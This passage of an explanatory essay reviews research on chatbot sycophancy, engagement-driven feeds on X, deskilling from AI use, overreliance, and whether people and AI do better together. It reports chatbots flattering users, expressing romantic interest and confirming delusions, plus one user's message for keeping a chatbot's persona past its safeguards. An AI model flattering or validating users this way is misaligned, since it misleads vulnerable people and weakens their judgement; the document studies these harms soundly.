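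In the logs, conversations also went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have become romantic. Either way, a company that judged its chatbot by engagement, measured as time spent, would have counted some of these conversations as successes.

### Engagement on X

Engagement has guided social media for much longer than it has guided chatbots. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared what X users say they care about with what the platform's algorithm shows them. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed 715 randomly selected users about 19 basic values, then compared each person's "Following" feed, from accounts they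 had chosen, with their "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects.

X's "For You" algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, because people often reply out of anger and the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that people who said they were Democrats saw more posts designed to provoke anger, for reasons that remain unclear.

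The survey reflects users' considered preferences more closely than a count of replies does. But showing that a feed conflicts with someone's values does not prove that it is bad for her. A person who values tolerance may have good reason to read what intolerant people are saying, and the study did not measure whether users' lives were worse.

### The paternalism objection

If ratings and engagement are poor guides, developers could decide for themselves what is good for people, but this is open to the objection of paternalism. A designer who overrides what people ask for, even for their own good, also reduces their agency. Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own may disempower the user, even if its developers mean well. They accept, however, that high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, which is often harmless,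 as when patients rely on a doctor.

Ibrahim and colleagues' last experiment supports the objection. They had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one valued its objectivity. Participants had tried all three, so their choice was better informed than a thumbs-up, and a designer can't dismiss it as ignorance. But it wasn't fully considered, because the conversations were short and nobody had told participants that three weeks of flattery might make their friends seem less satisfying.

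The strength of the objection depends on what the designer changes. Giving ratings less weight in training overrides nobody, because no user chose the weight and the model must have some default behaviour. A candid answer to the woman who asked whether she was right doesn't override her either, because it answers her question. But a lecture would override her if she said that she knew she was wrong and wanted some comfort.

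Romantic attachment is a harder case. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic interest in users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. The rule about sentience is easier to defend, because people need to know what they are talking to in order to decide how far to trust it. The rule about affection would take away something many adults deliberately seek, and a sample of 19 harmed people cannot show how many others would lose a harmless comfort. For some people, including some of GPT-4o's users, the alternative may be no company at all. Moore and colleagues reply that harmless use can change. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

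The objection is weakest in an emergency, because someone who survives a suicidal crisis can make her own choices later. Sharma and colleagues, who otherwise want people to discover their own values, say that immediate safety should come first when a user is in crisis.

### Better ways to find out what people want

Developers could reduce the need for paternalism by asking people about their considered preferences, which provides information that engagement data doesn't. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to their own values, and the order of posts was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement-based feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that attract engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also cared about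 the balance of the whole feed, which people can't express by rating one post at a time.

People do not always choose what they say they want. The 228 people Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed wanted emotional support and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. But when other people tried chatbots, most picked the one that was best at providing these. Relying on what people say also has risks. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds by users' stated values, and Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo users' tastes.

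Settings leave the decision to the user. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and promised a choice of several. This answers the paternalism objection most directly, but it protects vulnerable users least. Someone who believes that a chatbot has confirmed her cosmic mission is unlikely to choose a version that challenges her. One user studied by Moore and colleagues asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations.

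Users may also switch off an algorithm too late to undo its influence. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X in which turning on the "For You" feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. A change of opinion is not in itself a harm, but this one persisted after people went back to a chronological feed.

Developers can also measure how people are doing later. OpenAI promised in 2025 to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The three-week experiment supports this approach, since people rated the flattering chatbot higher after each session and its downside appeared only when they answered questions about the rest of their lives. Such effects are hard to measure, though, because even with well over a thousand participants, the researchers were looking for a difference of a fifth of a point. Satisfaction surveys,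 like thumbs-up ratings, also miss false beliefs that people are content with.

To find such harm, developers would have to check users' beliefs against facts, or find out what happened between the woman and her brother. That would mean collecting intimate data, and someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as good. The user could make part of that decision in advance. If she says she wants to get on better with her brother, the developer can ask her a month later whether they are getting on better, and judge the chatbot by a goal she chose.

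Companies have little commercial reason to do any of this if flattery brings people back, so Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add such tests and would hold back a model over its behaviour even when users liked the model.

Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, as saying that X changed its feed in July 2026. Part of the algorithm predicts whether a user will reply to a post, and Bier confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more posts of the same kind. X therefore multiplied the weight of that prediction by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this had greatly reduced the number of provocative posts, though Engadget's reporter had not noticed an improvement. Neither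 observation shows whether the feed now reflects what users care about, and someone would have to repeat the survey to find out.

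## What does respect for human cognition require?

A tool can please its users and still leave them thinking less well. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues want AI to respect people's cognitive capacities, but developers can check whether a system does so only if they turn that goal into testable requirements.

Four requirements cover most of what researchers have measured. A tool should not require more attention or memory than people have. People should be able to form an accurate picture of what it can do. They should rely on it only as far as it is reliable. They should not lose skills they need or value by using it. To test a tool that screens job applications, a developer could count the errors recruiters miss at the end of a long day, ask them to predict which applications the tool will misjudge, compare how often they accept its good and bad advice, and have them assess applications without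 it six months later.

### Attention and understanding

Alerts use up attention even when they help. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems draw a box on the screen around anything that resembles one. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that some doctors did not mind the boxes but found the sound alert disturbing, and that false alarms could be exhausting.

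Asking people to think harder can overload them too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. The odds of revising their work were about three times as high for students told what to fix as for students given only questions to reflect on. Novices often did not know how to act on the questions. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked best.

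People also need to know what the AI system they are using can do. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers an AI assistant that could see their code. All of them had used AI coding assistants before, yet some still had to ask whether this one could see their code.

Developers can explain their systems better, and schools and employers can teach people to cope with systems that nobody can fully explain. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) recommend both in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, because users differ in what they understand and a transparent system can still confuse them. Hughes and colleagues define human-centred explanation as a design process rather than a technique, so developers would begin by studying how their users make decisions.

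### Overreliance and underreliance

Suppose a screening tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. A recruiter accepts 75 of them at random because she can't tell which are right.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts the advice** | Justified reliance: about 56 cases | Overreliance: about 19 cases |
| **She rejects the advice** | Underreliance: about 19 cases | Justified doubt: about 6 cases |

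Her acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy exactly, yet she responds wrongly in about 38 cases. If she had accepted everything, she would have been wrong in only 25. To do better than that, she needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the tool more where it is more reliable. She might learn, for example, that it reads job titles well but misjudges people who have taken career breaks, which she could not learn from an overall accuracy figure.

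A user who accepts wrong advice from an AI tool is overrelying on it only if their own judgement or a check would have done better. If nobody could have spotted the mistake, the fault lies with the tool.

### Why an explanation can backfire

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that explaining an AI's advice often fails to help people notice when the advice is bad, because checking every explanation takes effort. People instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. They then accept more of the AI's advice, including the bad advice.

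In an experiment, 199 people looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and estimated how each swap would affect carbohydrates and flavour. Its advice was correct 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one.

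Anyone who compared the list with the photo could have seen that something was missing. But when the AI was wrong, participants who received its advice and explanation straight away chose its suggested ingredient 64% of the time. They chose the correct one only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for participants without AI.

No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanations. Evidence that explanations can increase acceptance comes from earlier studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite.

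### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues also tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people's habit of accepting advice without examining it. In one version, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The delay was meant to give people time to form their own answer, which they would then use the explanation to check.

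The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to replace. The column for questions the AI got right is calculated from the other two.

| | AI wrong (25% of questions) | AI right (75%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Advice with a forcing function | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

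Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people still did worse than those who had no AI. But overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants also seem to have rejected slightly more good advice, so underreliance rose somewhat as overreliance fell. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, forcing functions would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. They could still be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

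Forcing functions also take time. In the invented hiring example, a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 applications would add more than eight hours to the recruiters' work. Making them decide first would add far more time. If a proper decision without the tool takes the original six minutes, the entire 67-hour saving disappears.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated how much they liked the forcing designs at 3.62 out of 5 and the others at 3.78, a small difference that could be due to chance. Still, a developer who chose between the designs by user ratings would have picked the ones that led to more overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues point to a similar result in education, where students preferred easy, passive teaching and thought they learned more from it,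 but learned more from demanding, active teaching.

### What people say about their own thinking

Much of the concern about AI and thinking rests on what people report. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of that use. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, and that such thinking generally took less effort with AI. They were less likely to report thinking critically about a task when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do it, and more likely to when they were more confident in their own.

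Participants also said they spent less effort gathering information and writing, and more checking the results and fitting them to their purpose. One teacher, for example, generated a picture about hand-washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers, and changed her prompt. Others skipped such checks because they were short of time, did not consider checking part of their job, or did not know the subject well enough to improve the answer.

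The survey cannot show whether people relied on AI too much, because Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's output was right. People whose trust is calibrated may check less because the AI is very good at a task, but they would give the same answers as people who check less because it sounds confident, whose trust may not be calibrated. Less effort also does not necessarily mean worse thinking or a lasting loss of ability.

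### Does AI help people learn?

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether they lose or gain ability. Fan distinguishes *Y*, the work a person produces with AI, from learning, Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ and *K*₁ are what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of using it. Ideally, researchers measure *K*₁ after a delay and with unfamiliar problems.

*Y* and Δ*K* can move in opposite directions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised with GPT-4, another with a version of it that had safeguards to make it give hints instead of solutions, and a third without AI. According to Fan, students with the ordinary version did 48% better than the third group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI.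 Students with the hints version did 127% better in practice and had no detectable loss in the exam. A developer who looked only at practice scores would have considered both versions successful.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, programmers who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. On average, AI did not make the programmers significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

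*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 1,222 people, found that the effect can appear within minutes. In the first experiment, some participants could use GPT-5 while they solved 12 fraction problems, then lost access without warning for the last three. They solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout, and skipped nearly twice as many.

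But that experiment exaggerated the gap. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants whom the AI had helped. When they selected participants by a test beforehand, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on their answers.

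In both of these studies, people who asked AI for answers later did worse than those who asked for hints or explanations. Seven of Shen and Tamkin's programmers asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the average for those without AI. The four who let the AI write all their code averaged 39%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking better questions would prevent the harm. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who said they had never used the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had no access to it. Both groups worked unaided, so at least some of that difference probably reflects who chose not to use AI.

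There is better evidence that a tool's design matters, because researchers can assign designs at random. Besides the trial with high-school students, Fan cites a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, in which participants practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. The practice raised most of the measured skills by almost a full standard deviation, a large effect. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared three tools for learning programming in a study of 54 people: an unrestricted chatbot, an AI teacher that withheld complete solutions, and a tutor with the same restriction plus a workbench for writing, running and correcting code. The group with the workbench improved most. Its advantage over the AI teacher may come from practice on the workbench, since both tools withheld solutions, but with fewer than 20 people in each group it could also be due to chance.

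Few studies have followed people for long, and their results conflict. Fan reports that, in Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a surprise test after 45 days.

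Larger data sets cover more people and longer periods but cannot establish cause. FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses one such study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which Fan says covered 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. They did better on unsupervised work and worse on supervised tests, as we would expect if many were getting answers from AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those who showed signs of relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to elite contests.

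### Do experts lose their skills?

Relying on AI may keep learners from gaining a skill and cause experts to lose one they already have. The best-known evidence of this deskilling is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced AI for other colonoscopies. According to *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a common type of polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.1%. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop.

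Pedersen and colleagues got a different result in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
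| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The results are consistent with a modest loss among the experienced doctors, but a fall as large as the Polish one would be just outside the margin of error.

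Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, so they may have become used to waiting for the box to appear. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so any such habit could have faded. The studies also counted different things, since not every polyp is an adenoma.

The Norwegian trial is less reassuring about trainees. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, so they might have been expected to improve with the extra practice. AI could have slowed their learning without reducing the skill they already had. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found instead that doctors trained with AI later did better without it than those trained conventionally. But that study had only six doctors, so the AI-trained ones may have been more talented.

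### Which skills are worth keeping?

People have long handed mental work to tools, which is called cognitive offloading, and others have long worried about it. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Viberg and colleagues point out that offloading can free people to think about harder things. If a skill is no longer useful and nobody misses it, losing it does no harm. Guest, who is far more critical of AI, concedes that calculators may have weakened adults' long division and that "we tolerate this".

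Guest's three categories help to sort the evidence, because they depend on whether people's skills stay the same (replacement), improve (enhancement) or decline (displacement).

| Use of AI | Effect on what people could do without it | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 for mathematics practice | Exam scores 17% lower | Displacement |
| The same model with safeguards | No detectable loss | Replacement |
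| Assessing and guiding people's practice of empathic communication | Large improvement | Enhancement |
| Helping programmers with a new library | Quiz scores of 50% against 67% | Displacement |
| Detecting polyps, while doctors still use it with other patients | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.1% | Displacement, if AI was the cause |
| Detecting polyps, after experienced doctors stop using it | No detectable change | Replacement |

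The first two rows involve the same model, so a change in design can move a tool from one category to another. Guest classifies using ChatGPT for essays as displacement. In a trial with 117 participants that Fan describes, using it improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on how much they learned.

Displacement is harmful only if the skill still matters. One reason it might is that the tool can fail. Guest quotes Ponomareva, a Russian writer on spaceflight, who warned that cosmonauts who only monitor an automatic system will lose the skills they need when it breaks down. Lee and colleagues attribute the general point to Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that machines take over the routine work and leave people to handle the exceptions when they are out of practice.

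People also need skill to check a tool that is still working, so the programmers' poor scores on finding errors are more worrying than forgotten commands would be. If AI becomes so reliable that nobody has to check its code, losing the skill of finding errors will matter as little as losing the ability to do long division. But programmers who cannot find errors cannot judge when AI has become that reliable.

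The case is clearer for experienced doctors, whose results in Norway did not detectably improve with AI. If using it weakens their unaided detection, patients get no detectable benefit to offset that loss.

Employers and workers may disagree about which skills matter. A company that always has the software may not care whether its staff can work without it, but the architects Cooley described found that their next employer did care. People can also value a skill for its own sake. Someone who enjoys writing loses something if she stops being able to do it, even if an AI writes better letters than she does.

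In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that people could delegate routine tasks almost completely when the risk is low and mistakes are easy to reverse, and stay more involved in learning, health and other high-stakes decisions. Screening job applications is routine for a recruiter, but a rejected applicant can seldom reverse the result, so the recruiter has to stay good at screening. If she reviewed 50 of the 1,000 applications without the tool, at six minutes each instead of two, she would spend a little over three extra hours. This would keep her in practice, and comparing her decisions with the tool's would show her where they disagree.

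## Do people and AI do better together than apart?

A recruiter who stays in practice may still make worse decisions with a screening tool than the tool would make alone. To find out, researchers have to measure the human-AI system, meaning the people, the AI and the organisation around them as a single unit performing a task. Testing the tool alone shows how accurate its ratings are, and a survey shows whether recruiters like it, but neither shows how many applications the recruiters and the tool judge correctly together.

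Researchers can compare this joint result (*T*) with what the person achieves alone (*H*), or with the better of what the person and the AI each achieve alone (*H* and *A*). The first difference, *T* − *H*, is called augmentation, and the second, *T* − max(*H*, *A*), is called synergy.

Suppose a recruiter working alone is right 78% of the time about whether applicants meet a job's requirements, an AI tool alone is right 84% of the time, and the two together are right 81% of the time. Augmentation, the gain over the recruiter alone, is +3 percentage points. Synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, is −3. A user-centred team would compare the recruiter's work with and without the tool, find an improvement and probably stop there. But 19 in every 100 applicants would get a wrong decision, compared with 16 if the employer used the tool alone.

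### When can a pair beat both its members?

Synergy is possible when the person and the AI make different errors and someone can tell whose answer to trust. If the recruiter's errors are independent of the tool's, their answers to a yes-or-no question combine like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recruiter right** | 65.5% | 12.5% |
| **Recruiter wrong** | 18.5% | 3.5% |

The recruiter and the tool disagree about 31% of applications. If she always picked the right answer when they disagreed, the pair would be right 96.5% of the time. If she tossed a coin each time, the pair would be right 81% of the time, which is the result in the example. To beat the tool, she would have to pick the right answer in more than 60% of disagreements. If she was wrong about every application that the tool got wrong, the pair could never be right more than 84% of the time by choosing between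 their answers.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that when there are several options, a person and an AI may settle on one that neither proposed at first, instead of choosing between their initial answers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 14 points better than people alone (augmentation of +14) but 4 points worse than the AI alone (synergy of −4). They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

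Confidence can also help, if it is a good guide to who is right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) examined human-model pairs that classified images. The gain from combining them was 2.1% where the person and the model differed least in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy, and 5.8% where they differed most.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments produced 370 comparisons, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things rather than holding a conversation. To combine different kinds of score, they converted each result to Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

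Average augmentation was 0.64, a medium to large gain. Average synergy was −0.23, a small loss. It varied with the task and with who was better at it:

| Comparisons | Average synergy (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All 370 | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| People alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

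Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks went better because these tasks mix parts that need insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose an answer. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

The average loss may be slightly exaggerated. Chance affects which of two measured averages is higher, so the "better of the two" tends to look better than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where working together might be most valuable.

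### Results with newer models

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked for synergy only in experiments with generative AI, which can write, explain and discuss. They built a system of AI agents that searches the literature, reads the papers, extracts the results and updates itself as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026, it had found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, with an average augmentation of 0.53 and an average synergy of −0.35. Synergy is still negative on average, but the margins of error are too wide to say that it has worsened since the earlier review.

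Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether AI improved people's performance, but not whether people working with AI did better than the AI alone. The agents may also have missed or misread studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Trials of medical diagnosis illustrate the pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports results from Goh and colleagues, who gave doctors GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which 70 clinicians worked with a model that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, some of whom received suggestions from GPT-5.

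| Trial | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI gives its opinion first | 75% | 90% | 85% | +10 | −5 |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | +20.3 | −19.6 |

The +2 and the −5 could both be due to chance, so Everett and colleagues' pairs may have done as well as the AI, but they did not clearly do better.

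Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded clinicians' answers before they saw GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 cases, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The clinicians corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. These clinicians trusted the AI too little, whereas the participants in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment trusted it too much. Forcing functions, which helped in the food experiment, might well have made the kidney diagnoses worse.

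These were written cases with a single correct diagnosis, and real patients' cases are less clear-cut. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies, which found that language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

Members of the public did worse than the doctors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to say what might be wrong in a medical scenario and what to do about it. Three older models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios. People who used the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

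Some of the trouble arose because people left out information that the model needed, which happened in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models also contributed by giving inconsistent advice. When two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people did not always include it in their answer.

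### Cases of synergy

Some human-AI pairs do better than either the person or the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points, enough to beat the model alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model that scored only 39% alone, still raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

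Riedl and Weidmann call these gains "AI synergy", but by the definitions above they are augmentation, because the comparison is with people working alone. The gain was roughly 8 points with GPT-4o, the stronger model, and 16 with Llama, the weaker one, yet people got more answers right with GPT-4o. An employer should therefore choose the arrangement with the best joint result, even if another produces a larger gain over people alone.

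People also differed in how well they worked with AI, a skill partly separate from answering questions on their own. The better collaborators wrote prompts that took account of what the AI knew or needed to know. Being able to converse with the AI may also have helped. In a different experiment that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, the AI gave advice and people could not reply, and people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But conversation is not enough by itself, since Bean and colleagues' participants could converse as much as they liked.

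In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with suggestions from a language model did about 10% better than people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. All three setups started from the recommendations of a conventional mathematical method. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining the best expert's forecasts of new ventures with those of the best model. But the researchers combined the forecasts after they were made, so the expert and the model couldn't correct each other.

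### How people divide the work with AI

In the 2026 meta-analysis, augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI did different parts of a task. The studies differed in other ways too, so whether dividing the task caused this still needs testing. The result fits the earlier explanation of why decision tasks go badly, since a recruiter who repeats all of the tool's work adds something only if they are better than the tool at some part of it.

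AI agents make it easier to divide a task. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could do everything a human partner could, including writing and editing text, choosing images and sending messages. The teams made 11,024 ads. The researchers had people rate the ads and then ran them on X, where users saw them about five million times.

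Counting only people as workers, teams with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than all-human teams, so one person with an agent made about three-quarters as many ads as two people. The agent teams wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. Better text brought more clicks and better images lowered the cost per click, and overall the two kinds of team did about equally well on X. The agent teams' ads were also more alike.

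When working with the agent rather than a human colleague, people delegated 17% more work, made 62% fewer direct edits to the text, and sent more messages about the task and fewer about feelings or rapport. People who delegated more produced better text but not better images, so delegating seemed to help where the agent was good at the work. However, people chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways.

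Ju and Aral compared AI agents with human colleagues. An experiment at Procter & Gamble, cited in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), made the same comparison and found that individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks. This comparison helps an employer decide whether to hire a second person, but it cannot show synergy, because that would require knowing what the AI could have made alone.

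*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that adding collaborators could lower performance when nobody coordinated them. The study ran 1,482 sessions of data analysis with simulated people. A shared memory and a rule requiring a particular participant to approve certain actions improved the results, most clearly in teams of three. Real colleagues may behave differently from simulated ones.

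### What people do with Claude

Experiments show how well human-AI pairs do on tasks that researchers choose. Davis (2026) argues in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* that researchers should also study the interaction itself, because a finished product does not show how the partners adapted to each other. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups do this with conversations between its customers and Claude. Anthropic (2026) says the groups wrote their own questions and may publish results inconvenient for the company. Claude answered the questions about each conversation, and the groups saw only the totals.

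In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude. The person led and Claude assisted in 72% of them, and Claude did the work with little or no human input in 18%. The latter share ranged from about 5% for personal medical guidance to 59% for making slides.

Shao and colleagues classed 56% of the tasks people brought to Claude as consequential or high-stakes, because they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or could do major harm. Anthropic's summary describes this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task to classify, so such tasks appeared in about 37% of all conversations.

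As the stakes rose, people became less likely to use Claude's answer unchanged. But they substantially reworked it in 60% of consequential tasks and only 52% of high-stakes ones, where they more often asked for explanations instead. They may have examined the most important answers with particular care. Shao and colleagues also suggest that oversight may weaken where it matters most, because people who can only ask what an answer means are poorly placed to correct it.

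About half the conversations contained some friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer. People usually tried to fix the problem, and some methods worked better than others. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction led to clarification, refinement or learning 81.5% of the time.

All these figures depend on an AI's labels. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared the AI's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public collection, and revised the questions until the labels fully matched. This match is weak evidence that the labels are accurate for 250,000 other conversations, because the questions were adjusted to fit those ten. Anthropic reports that some questions worked on the public collection but gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. The sample also excludes Anthropic's business customers.

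The other two groups have published only early results. At Oxford, the Human Information Processing Lab found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed, though the influence may have run both ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is studying Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It compares the actual time tasks took to Claude's estimates of the time they would have taken without AI, and finds that newer models seem to save more time. This comparison measures augmentation and depends on estimates by the AI under study, although Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study.

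Anthropic found in its own research on Claude Code that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to build but only 20% of those about how to build it. None of this work measured what Claude would have achieved alone, so it doesn't show whether people made the result better or worse, even when they led the conversation from start to finish.

### Tool or teammate?

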